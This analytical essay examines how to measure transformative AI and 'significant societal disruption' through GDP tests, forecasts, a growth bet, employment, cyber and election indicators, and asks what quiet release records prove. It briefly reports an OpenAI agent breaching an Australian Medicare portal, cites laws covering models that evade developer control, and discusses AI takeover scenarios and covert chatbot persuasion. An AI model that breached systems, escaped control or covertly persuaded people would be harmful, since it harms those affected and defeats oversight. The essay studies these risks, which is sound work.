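The second event has thirty more years in which to happen, so it can't be less likely than the first. Yet all three groups gave it a lower probability. Only 23 respondents were experts in the field, and nobody was paid for accuracy, but the pattern suggests that many of them were forecasting their own idea of transformative AI instead of the event in the definition.

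### What forecasters expect

Metaculus has asked "When will we have transformative AI?" since November 2023, in a question by Will Aldred and Matthew Barnett. A separate question is when the world's real GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a prediction market question, uses the same rule and gives an example. If the highest gross world product (GWP) through 2025 were $100 trillion, GWP in 2026 would have to exceed $130 trillion.

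The table shows the median forecasts for both Metaculus questions at four dates. They come from Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), a later copy of Aldred and Barnett's question, and Longterm Wiki, which archives forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Transformative AI | World GDP above 130% of its previous peak |
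|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | June 2037 | October 2050 |
| October 2025 | May 2042 | January 2055 |
| November 2025 | February 2044 | December 2055 |
| February 2026 | May 2040 | October 2059 |

Anyone who read the first forecast as a date for 30% growth would be off by 12 to 19 years. The two forecasts moved in opposite directions between November and February. Different people may have answered the two questions. The number of forecasters on the GDP question stayed at 114 from October to February, so a few people changing their minds could explain some of the movement. All of these forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra.

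Forecasters don't think human-level AI would guarantee a year of 30% growth in world GDP. In October 2025, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance of at least one such year in the 15 years after human-level AI is developed.

### A fully specified test

In August 2026, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll that fast growth would arrive by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which cover all six parts of a test.

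| Part | Term of the bet |
|---|---|
| Quantity | US real GDP per capita, counting only human beings |
| Instrument | Quarterly series A939RX from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) |
| Threshold | At least 15% growth |
| Comparison | The highest quarter on record up to one year earlier |
| Time window | Any quarter up to the last quarter of 2033 |
| Judge | The BEA's published figures, with a neutral arbiter for disputes |

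The fast-growth side wins as soon as the BEA publishes figures for a qualifying quarter. If the published growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides wait for the BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions do not change the outcome of a settled bet. The main undecided detail is the arbiter, whom the two sides will choose only if they need one.

The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, or odds of 4 to 1. At those odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even if its probability is 20%, because a 20% chance of winning $240,000 balances an 80% chance of losing $60,000. The two sides must therefore disagree about whether the probability is above or below 20%, but both could think fast growth unlikely, for example if the side betting on it put the probability at 35% and the other side put it at 5%.

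Comparing GDP per capita with its previous peak ensures that a recovery from a recession doesn't count as fast growth. Suppose GDP per capita falls from 100 to 90 and a year later reaches 104. Growth from the low point is 104/90 − 1, or 15.6%, which would meet a simple year-on-year threshold. Growth from the previous peak is only 4%, so the fast-growth side doesn't win.

This clause can also delay a correct "yes". Suppose a war cuts output from 100 to 70, after which AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. Output reaches 91 after one year, still below the old peak, and 118 after two years, which meets the threshold. The delay matters if the deadline falls between the end of the first year and the end of the second.

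Despite the bet's title, no clause requires AI to be the cause. In principle, a disaster could meet the test. If a pandemic killed 15% of the population and output fell by only 2%, GDP per capita would rise by about 15.3%. In practice, leaving out the cause seems sensible. According to Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, GDP per capita in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and it is hard to think of anything besides AI that could raise that rate to 15% in the United States by 2033.

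The shortcut works less well for small countries. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there for tax reasons. Another prediction-market question, *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?*, covers any developed country with more than two million people. Without the words "due to AI", a repeat of Ireland's jump would pass. But including them means waiting for economists to work out how much of the growth AI caused, and they may not agree.

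### What growth figures can miss

Growth is a slow signal, mainly because businesses take time to adopt a technology. Publication adds a shorter delay, since the BEA's first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 will not come out until early 2034. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the events that matter most for safety could happen while businesses are still adopting AI. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

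A political or military takeover might need only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. But to speed up the whole economy, AI would have to be cheaper than the workers it replaced, and companies would have to design products and build factories. Governments might also keep their best AI research to themselves in a new cold war, so that it never raised growth.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World growth did not pick up much until around 1850. A growth test would therefore have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history for about 150 years. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies and accepts that growth could accelerate before power shifts. His argument doesn't settle the order,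 but it is enough to show that a growth test would make a poor alarm.

Growth figures can also be wrong about the size of a change that has already happened. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect official statistics to struggle with AI's effects on the quality of services and the way businesses work. Falling prices are especially awkward. Suppose people spend $2 of every $100 on some service, such as legal advice. AI then cuts its price by 99%, and people use ten times as much of it. They now spend 20 cents on it, and nothing else in the economy changes. Measured growth depends on which prices the statisticians use:

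| Method | Measured growth |
|---|---|
| Value everything at the old prices | 18% |
| Value everything at the new prices | 0.2% |
| Take the geometric mean of the two growth factors | 8.7% |
| Miss the price fall and count only spending | −1.8% |

The BEA's chained GDP figures use the third method, applied to each pair of neighbouring periods. The same change in people's lives could therefore pass a 15% threshold, fall well short of it or look like a small recession. If the service became free, spending on it would disappear from GDP, apart from any advertising that paid for it.

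A GDP test could miss a catastrophe that transformed society while output fell. One response is to measure energy use instead, since AI that seized the world's resources would presumably use a great deal of energy even if the human economy collapsed. Metaculus has a question on when world energy use will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. In October 2025, the median forecast was August 2073, 18 years later than for GDP. An energy test would still miss a catastrophe that only destroyed things, and it could miss AI that made the economy richer without using much more energy.

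Society can also change enormously without any acceleration in growth. At a steady 3% a year, the world economy would be 19 times as large after a century. AI might be the only thing keeping growth at 3% by then, and a test that requires a jump in growth would not detect AI's effect.

### The bottleneck argument

Economists disagree widely about how much growth to expect from AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years with forecasts of more than 30% growth in a single year.

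The main argument for low estimates is that the tasks hardest to automate limit overall growth. The economist William Baumol made a version of it in the 1960s. The Gradient illustrates it with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. AI makes writing 100 times as fast but doesn't help with construction. People don't want essays instead of houses, so the whole economy might only double in size.

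The formula for speeding up research gives the same result. If half of all work goes into writing, and people want essays and buildings in fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of 1.98. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people divide the rest among themselves, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f).

This limit applies to the size of the economy, so its effect on growth depends on how quickly AI takes over the work. Doubling output over 20 years requires growth of about 3.5% a year, while doubling it over four years requires 19%. If everyone AI replaced could immediately do something equally useful, AI would have to take over only about 13% of all work to increase output by 15% in one year, but about 93% to keep growth at 30% for ten years. A single burst of automation that soon ran into a bottleneck could therefore be enough to win the August bet, but not to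 pass a test that required ten years of fast growth.

In reality, a replaced lawyer can't become an electrician overnight, so even the one-year threshold would take more automation than 13%. The Gradient points out that housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up over a third of US GDP, and that they are heavily regulated and involve complex physical work. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* that automating every remote job would raise output significantly but probably wouldn't cause explosive growth, because most jobs involve physical actions.

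The same limit applies to research. In another of the Gradient's examples, AI summarises scientific papers, but the next paper still has to wait for the laboratory work. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones conclude that automating most research tasks has very different effects on growth from automating all of them.

Some of the Gradient's supporting evidence is less convincing now, such as its suggestion that OpenAI had put off training GPT-5 because making models bigger was becoming less attractive than human tinkering. But the bottleneck argument doesn't depend on any particular limit of 2023 models. As long as something essential remains slow, it will take up a growing share of people's time and spending.

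### The reply from automated research

Those who expect explosive growth think AI could remove the bottlenecks by improving itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI can do more research, which produces still better AI.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Let r be the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, with a fixed stock of chips, and the amount it does is proportional to its efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

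2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, every doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. If r is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last. With a first doubling of one year, the model would then fit an infinite number of doublings into 3.4 years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" in the same way, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Nothing real can become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate at some point. It is better read as a prediction of very fast progress until something outside the model limits it.

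A shortage of computing power or data could limit AI research. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and faster thinking doesn't produce more chips by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore adds a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and some of the extra money pays for more computing power and data. This might ease the shortage, but it makes the argument partly circular as a forecast of growth, because the economy has to grow to fund the research that makes it grow.

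Simple models of automated research also assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this leads to the absurd conclusion that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper's own model separates efficiency, or how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Making AI more efficient is like hiring more of the same researchers, which may not help if they can't come up with good research ideas.

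So the reply to the bottleneck argument is strongest for software, and only if AI can do all the essential parts of research. Even then, an explosion in AI capabilities would not immediately enable AI to build houses or run clinical trials. AI researchers might invent robots that could, but people would still have to manufacture them in large numbers and get permission to use them. Both sides could therefore be right for several years, with AI improving extremely quickly while GDP grew at close to its normal rate.

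### AI's effect on growth so far

The clearest effect of AI on the economy so far comes from building data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates that this had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with a simulated one without the boom.

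The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending on data centres and their computers exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that. An imported chip adds the same amount to investment and to imports, and GDP subtracts imports, so buying the chip leaves GDP unchanged. The boom in AI companies' share prices also made people richer and encouraged them to spend. Including this extra spending raises Furman's estimate to 0.6%. He stresses that the estimate comes from just one model.

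A year earlier, Furman had published a figure that made AI look far more important. Investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). That figure is a share of six months' growth, not a percentage of GDP, and it doesn't subtract imports. It also doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without the investment boom. Furman thought lower interest rates and electricity prices might then have produced about half as much growth elsewhere. People who quote only the 92% could easily conclude that AI is already driving the economy.

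Neither estimate measures how much useful work AI does. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman left productivity gains from AI out of his simulation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues also found small effects on productivity. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when most companies were using AI lightly or not at all.

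A 0.3% gain built up over about two years is a fiftieth of what the August bet requires in one year. In Furman's model, the total effect of data-centre investment reaches about 0.7% by the end of 2028 if that investment keeps rising by half a percent of GDP every year, so more construction won't make up the difference. For MacAskill's side to win, people would have to get far more useful work out of AI, and the gains would have to reach the parts of the economy that AI has barely changed.

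## Turning "no significant societal disruption" into a measurement

GDP can grow at its usual rate while AI costs people their jobs, savings or lives, so growth figures can't show whether a model caused "no significant societal disruption". Someone who uses the phrase could mean that the model caused none of the following:

- sudden mass harm, such as an epidemic that someone starts with an engineered virus
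- slow change in work, such as ten years in which companies hire fewer and fewer graduates
- damage to institutions or public debate, such as an election result that half the country refuses to believe
- loss of security, such as a steady rise in successful cyberattacks.

A measurable version of "no significant societal disruption" probably needs a separate indicator for each kind of harm. An epidemic would be obvious within weeks, but a hiring slump might never produce a single newsworthy event, and economists could still be arguing about its cause ten years later.

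### Existing definitions and their thresholds

Several published definitions partly cover significant societal disruption. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes harms so large that developers should test for them before release. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (current wording from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) require large developers to plan for "catastrophic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definitions of a "serious incident" and a "systemic risk". *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposes definitions for the OECD. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* names "societal disruption" as one of three broad kinds of failure, alongside human misuse and misaligned AI.

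| Definition | Harm to people | Damage to property or the economy | Other disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk (Shevlane and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | War between states, significant erosion of public debate, widespread disempowerment of people and governments |
| Catastrophic risk (California and New York) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident | Not covered |
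| Serious incident (EU) | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm", with no figure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Systemic risk (EU) | No figure | "Significant impact" on the EU market | Negative effects on public security or society as a whole |
| Serious AI incident (OECD) | One death, or serious harm to health | "Serious harm", with no figure | Much the same as the EU's serious incident, plus serious breaches of labour and intellectual property law |
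| AI disaster (OECD) | No figure | No figure | Disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |
| Societal disruption (OpenAI) | No figure | No figure | Social tension, inequality, shifts in values and norms |

The thresholds for deaths range from one to tens of thousands. An incident that killed 60 people would be "serious" under the EU's definition and "catastrophic" under California's, but hundreds of times too small to be "extreme" under Shevlane and colleagues'. The definitions give figures only for deaths, injuries and money, not for how many lost jobs, how large a fall in public trust or what rate of cyberattacks would count as significant.

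Legislators could easily have chosen other figures for the legal thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and a later Assembly analysis gives 50. New York then adopted the same definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the change in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*).

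Both state laws count only the harm from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each would not qualify, even though they would do $2 billion of damage in total. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted with no meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A $5 billion cyberattack in which a criminal personally directs an AI agent therefore seems to fall outside the definition. So does a stock market crash, at least in New York, where the law excludes losses in the value of shares. If a model escapes control, however, both laws require the developer to report even a single injury.

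The EU's definition of systemic risk depends on "significant impact", but leaves "significant" undefined. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, lists examples such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, but gives no figures. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways of reducing four kinds of systemic risk. Between 51% and 78%, depending on the risk, agreed that it would help to have a third party set clear red lines that trigger a halt to development or deployment. The experts rated the general idea of red lines, so the results don't show where to set one.

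OpenAI's category is the closest in name to the informal rule but the least like a test. OpenAI expects some disruption to be inseparable from progress and some to be unavoidable, so by its own account a powerful model that caused none would be surprising. It also classifies scams and phishing as misuse, so a wave of AI-assisted fraud might not count as societal disruption.

Changes in work are the hardest to classify. The OECD's definitions cover breaches of labour law, but companies can usually lay people off lawfully. Shevlane and colleagues leave out "structural risks", which depend on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Mass unemployment would probably be one of these risks. If Shevlane and colleagues are right, evaluators can't predict it well from a model's test scores, so someone has to measure it after release.

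### Choosing a baseline

Every version of the test has three steps. Someone has to estimate what would have happened without AI, work out how much of the difference AI caused, and compare the result with a threshold. Let D be the gap between what happened and the baseline, s the share of that gap that AI caused, and T the threshold. The disruption is significant if

s × D > T

A perfect baseline would differ from the real world only in lacking AI, and s would be 100%. Real baselines also leave out other things.

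White-collar employment in the United States shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Compared with April 2023, the number of white-collar jobs is down by only about 700,000, roughly half as much.

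The trend is the better baseline for spotting a slowdown in hiring, because jobs that are never created don't count as losses. But it doesn't show what would have happened without AI, and it leaves out the pandemic, the hiring boom that followed and the rise in interest rates from 2022. To meet a threshold of 750,000 jobs, AI would have to account for more than half of the gap. The Burning Glass report lists AI only as a possible cause.

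Comparing groups of workers rules out some of these rival explanations, since high interest rates affect workers of all ages, whether or not their jobs are exposed to AI. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly AI-exposed occupations was about 19% below its baseline. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists compared industries instead and found that industries that had adopted more AI tended to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth.

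These comparisons aren't perfect either. The industries that use the most AI include computing, which may be more sensitive to interest rates than most. A quarter of American workplaces now use AI, so fewer industries are left untouched to serve as a comparison group. And when laid-off copywriters apply for jobs in other fields, they increase competition there, which makes the "unaffected" group look worse and the effect of AI look smaller.

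### Deciding whether AI was the cause

Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Using the companies' own explanations avoids the baseline problem, but Lichtenberg points out that the count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave.

It may also include layoffs that AI didn't cause. A company has an incentive to blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) thinks it may be premature to attribute the layoffs to automation alone, because there is little evidence so far that generative AI makes workplaces more productive.

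Even an honest company may find it hard to say what "because of AI" means. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks job cuts, has said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, the money for those roles is going to AI. A company that lays off fifty people to pay for AI computing power has cut jobs because of AI, even though AI doesn't do their work. Those cuts should count in a test of disruption, but not in a test of whether AI can replace workers.

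The count averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. Goldman also modelled AI's net effect on employment, and in June 2026 it estimated a loss of roughly 11,000 jobs a month across the industries that AI affects. Neither method is clearly right, and the choice between them would change the result of a test with a threshold of 100,000 jobs a year, because the count gives about 60,000 a year and the model gives about 132,000.

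### Why attribution to a single model usually fails

The informal rule normally applies to a single model, which is considered acceptable if it caused no significant disruption. This makes attribution much harder, mainly because models can substitute for one another.

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 cyberattacks using five similar AI models, 200 with each, and could have carried out only 400 without AI. Together, the models caused 600 attacks, in the sense that those attacks would not otherwise have happened. But if any one of the models had never existed, the criminals would have used the other four and still carried out 1,000 attacks, so by the same definition no model caused any attacks on its own.

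The evidence seldom shows which model was involved. A company that announces layoffs may attribute them to AI, but it has no reason to say which model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in November 2026 that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, so a victim has little chance of finding out which model was used.

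Companies also release models too close together for statistics to separate their effects. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in between. If hiring falls at the end of the year, any of these models could be the cause, and so could tools that companies bought in 2025.

People can trace a harm to one model when it comes from a single event and someone has the logs. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. There was no doubt whose agent it was, though the government did not learn of the breach until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor. Harms that can be traced to one model tend to be this small, while large ones, such as a million missing jobs, have many contributors.

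The California and New York laws set a lower threshold, requiring only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. This avoids the puzzle about the five interchangeable models, since each of them contributed to 200 attacks. But both laws exclude risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

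Another option is to split the harm according to market share. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled on a case about DES, a harmful drug that many companies had made to the same formula. Victims could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken, so the court let them claim damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. A disruption test could split the 600 extra attacks in the same way, at 120 per model. AI companies would first have to publish how much people use each model and for what, and nobody could publish these figures for open-weight models that run on private computers.

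Without something like this, a test of whether one particular model caused significant disruption will nearly always be negative, even if AI as a whole caused a great deal. It makes more sense to test for the combined disruption from all the AI systems in use over some period.

### A sample test

The table sets out two such tests, which use the same four indicators but different thresholds. Test A is meant to show whether society is changing in harmful ways, and Test B whether anything has gone badly wrong.

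| Indicator | Baseline | Time window | Threshold in Test A | Threshold in Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and losses | No harm from AI | Year to November 2026 | One death that AI directly or indirectly led to | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property lost, in one incident |
| US employment | Pre-pandemic trend (A) or 2019 average (B) | November 2026 | 750,000 fewer white-collar jobs | Unemployment 0.5 percentage points higher |
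| Cyber incidents | Spring 2026 (A) or no such disruption (B) | Any month in autumn 2026 | Three times as many reported breaches | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US elections and public opinion | 2024 elections (A) or opinion without AI (B) | November 2026 midterms | Ten times as much spending on AI-generated ads | A shift of 2 percentage points in national opinion |

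These thresholds are all defensible. Both death thresholds and Test B's threshold for cyber incidents come from existing official definitions.

### Deaths and losses

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their complaints allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users. A court finding that ChatGPT contributed to at least one death in the period would meet Test A's threshold. No publicly known AI incident appears to have come near Test B's threshold.

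A baseline of zero is reasonable for individual cases, because investigators can read the conversation and judge what part it played. It would be badly wrong for totals. More than a billion people use AI, and the worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 a year. Among a billion people, that is about 90,000 deaths a year even if chatbots have no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause 900 deaths a year, eighteen times the threshold in the California and New York laws. But these deaths would be separate incidents, so they would not count under those laws, and normal changes in the suicide rate could easily hide them. A 1% decrease caused by chatbots would be just as hard to detect.

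### Employment

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). That is 0.3 percentage points above the 2019 average of 3.7%, so the answer to Test B is no. The answer to Test A is yes if AI caused at least half of the 1.5 million gap in white-collar jobs.

The two thresholds are about the same size. The American labour force is around 170 million people, so half a percentage point of unemployment is about 850,000 people, compared with 750,000 jobs in Test A. The tests give different results because one measures jobs and the other measures unemployment. The Burning Glass report attributes the gap to people who were never hired, and many of them are not unemployed. While white-collar employment fell, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a warehouse counts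 as employed, and one who gives up looking for work is not counted in the unemployment rate.

The choice of time window can also change the result. In May 2026, Challenger's firm counted 38,579 job cuts that employers blamed on AI, a record and about 40% of all cuts announced that month. In October, it counted 1,265. Under a threshold of 10,000 such cuts a month, May would have qualified as significant disruption and October would not.

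A longer window may not solve this if it doesn't include a recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. AI might therefore be able to replace many workers years before employers let them go, and employment figures would look healthy until a downturn. Another way to look for slow change could be to track how long people take to find new work. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers now take about five weeks longer, an increase neither test would detect.

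A test of disruption should report the jobs lost and gained through AI separately instead of subtracting one from the other. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, which is more than the 208,000 layoffs. But Lichtenberg warns that the two numbers aren't comparable, because the layoff figure counts announcements while the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. The new jobs also go to different people, so an unemployed graphic designer doesn't benefit when an electrician is hired.

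### Cyber incidents

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*). At that rate, the whole month would have had about 1,600 reports, more than eight times the monthly number in spring and well above Test A's threshold of three times.

Attribution matters less here than for employment because the increase is so large. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has said what share. Test A requires a rise from 200 reports a month to 600, an increase of 400, and the actual increase was about 1,400. AI would therefore have to be responsible for just under 30% of the increase for Test A to return a yes.

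The reports measure how often attackers got in, not how much damage they did. A single flaw in widely used software could also produce hundreds of reports from one campaign. Test B instead counts only serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*), but no publicly known attack seems to have caused enough disruption to meet this threshold. The threshold is very high because the disruption must be irreversible. A hospital that turned patients away for three weeks and then restored its records from a backup would not count.

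### Elections and public opinion

By one count, campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Nieman Lab, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*). That meets Test A's threshold of ten times the 2024 amount. But the ratio implies that 2024 spending was only about $60,000, so about $600,000 would have been enough to meet it. The spending also shows only that campaigns used AI, not that the ads changed anyone's mind.

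Test B measures whether AI changes people's minds, which requires an experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people and a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

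Multiplying the effect found in an experiment by the share of people reached gives the national effect. If 5% of voters had an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot that moved them by 21 points, national opinion would shift by about 1 point. Reaching Test B's threshold would require moving nearly 10% of voters by that much, all in the same direction. If both sides used equally persuasive chatbots, the effects would largely cancel out. There seems to be no good estimate of how many voters had such conversations before the midterms, so Test B can't give a positive result, but that isn't evidence that AI had no effect.

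### Opposite verdicts

| Indicator | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and losses | Yes, if a court upholds one claim | No known case |
| US employment | Yes, if AI caused at least half of the gap | No |
| Cyber incidents | Yes, if AI caused about 30% of the increase | No known case |
| US elections and public opinion | Yes | Not shown |

A single verdict also requires a rule for combining the indicators. The choice of rule does not affect the result of Test B, because no indicator reaches its threshold. Under Test A, the disruption is significant if one indicator is enough, and also if all four are required, provided the three conditions in the table hold. A company using Test B could therefore truthfully announce that AI had caused "no significant societal disruption" in 2026, and a critic using Test A could truthfully say the opposite, even if they agreed on all the facts.

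### Capacity to cope as a threshold

The OECD's definition of an AI disaster suggests a less arbitrary way to choose between thresholds. Perset and Aranda based it on United Nations and Red Cross definitions, under which a flood or an earthquake counts as a disaster if the affected community can't cope using its own resources. This test doesn't require a fixed number of deaths or dollars.

This threshold adjusts to the size of the community. Suppose a town has 20,000 workers, and its largest employer replaces 1,000 call-centre workers with AI. Local unemployment could rise by five percentage points, enough to overwhelm the town's charities and job centre, while national unemployment would rise by less than a thousandth of a point. Both sample tests would miss this disruption, but the OECD's definition could include it.

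Capacity can also be measured in some cases. If a regulator can process c breach reports a month and receives r, its backlog grows by r − c each month. A regulator that could process 600 a month would cope with Japan's spring figure of under 200, but at October's rate its backlog would grow by 1,000 a month. A backlog that keeps growing is a sign that the institution can't cope, regardless of how many breaches people consider normal. The same method would work for unemployment offices, courts and hospitals.

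The definition as written is looser than this, because it includes events that "may test" a society's capacity, as almost any serious incident does, as well as those that exceed it. A measure of backlog would also leave out other aspects of harm listed in *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article about the definitions, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether it could happen again.

Capacity also depends on things that have nothing to do with AI. Britain's cyber agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. It is unclear whether a country has exceeded its capacity to cope if it could have protected itself but didn't. A government could also change the test's answer from no to yes by cutting the regulator's staff, without any change in the models or how people used them.

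## Whether a quiet record shows that a model is safe or not transformative

Suppose a company and its critics agree on a test of disruption before a new class of models comes out, and a year later they all accept that the models caused no significant disruption. People draw two conclusions from a quiet record like this, and both can be wrong even if the record is accurate. One is that this class of models is not transformative, when it may not have had time to transform society. The other is that the next model is safe to release, when it could be dangerous even if the current ones are harmless.

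### The case for learning from releases

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the best case for relying on experience with earlier models. The company used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, a policy it calls "iterative deployment". Each release reveals how people misuse the model and gives society some time to adapt before a stronger one arrives.

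This argument is better than the informal rule because it relies on what a company learns from a release, including from what goes wrong. If criminals use a model for phishing, its developer can find out how and build a defence into the next one. The developer learns much less from a record with no problems. OpenAI also calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, which is a much weaker claim than that the next model is safe.

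Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees that releasing models gradually is helpful for now, with proper precautions, but doubts that progress is smooth enough for the policy to keep working. He expects "phase changes" between models, after which the old precautions fail or no longer match the new threats, and he thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 may have been examples. AI is also improving exponentially, so people who wait for visible effects will respond too late.

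When OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually, critics wanted it to publish the whole model at once. Nobody knew what would happen if it did, and when the full model came out, nothing happened. Mowshowitz thinks the caution looks silly only in hindsight, because the point of a gradual release is to find out what a model does while the company can still switch it off. The quiet outcome shows that GPT-2 was harmless, but not that OpenAI should have known this beforehand.

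Mowshowitz says gradual release works only if people use it partly "to figure out when to stop". For that, someone has to specify, before a release, which observation would halt the next one. If a company would go ahead whatever it observed, it may still learn something from the releases, but they don't test whether it should continue.

### What twenty quiet releases can rule out

Suppose each release has the same independent probability p of causing severe harm. The chance that n releases in a row cause none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

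p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

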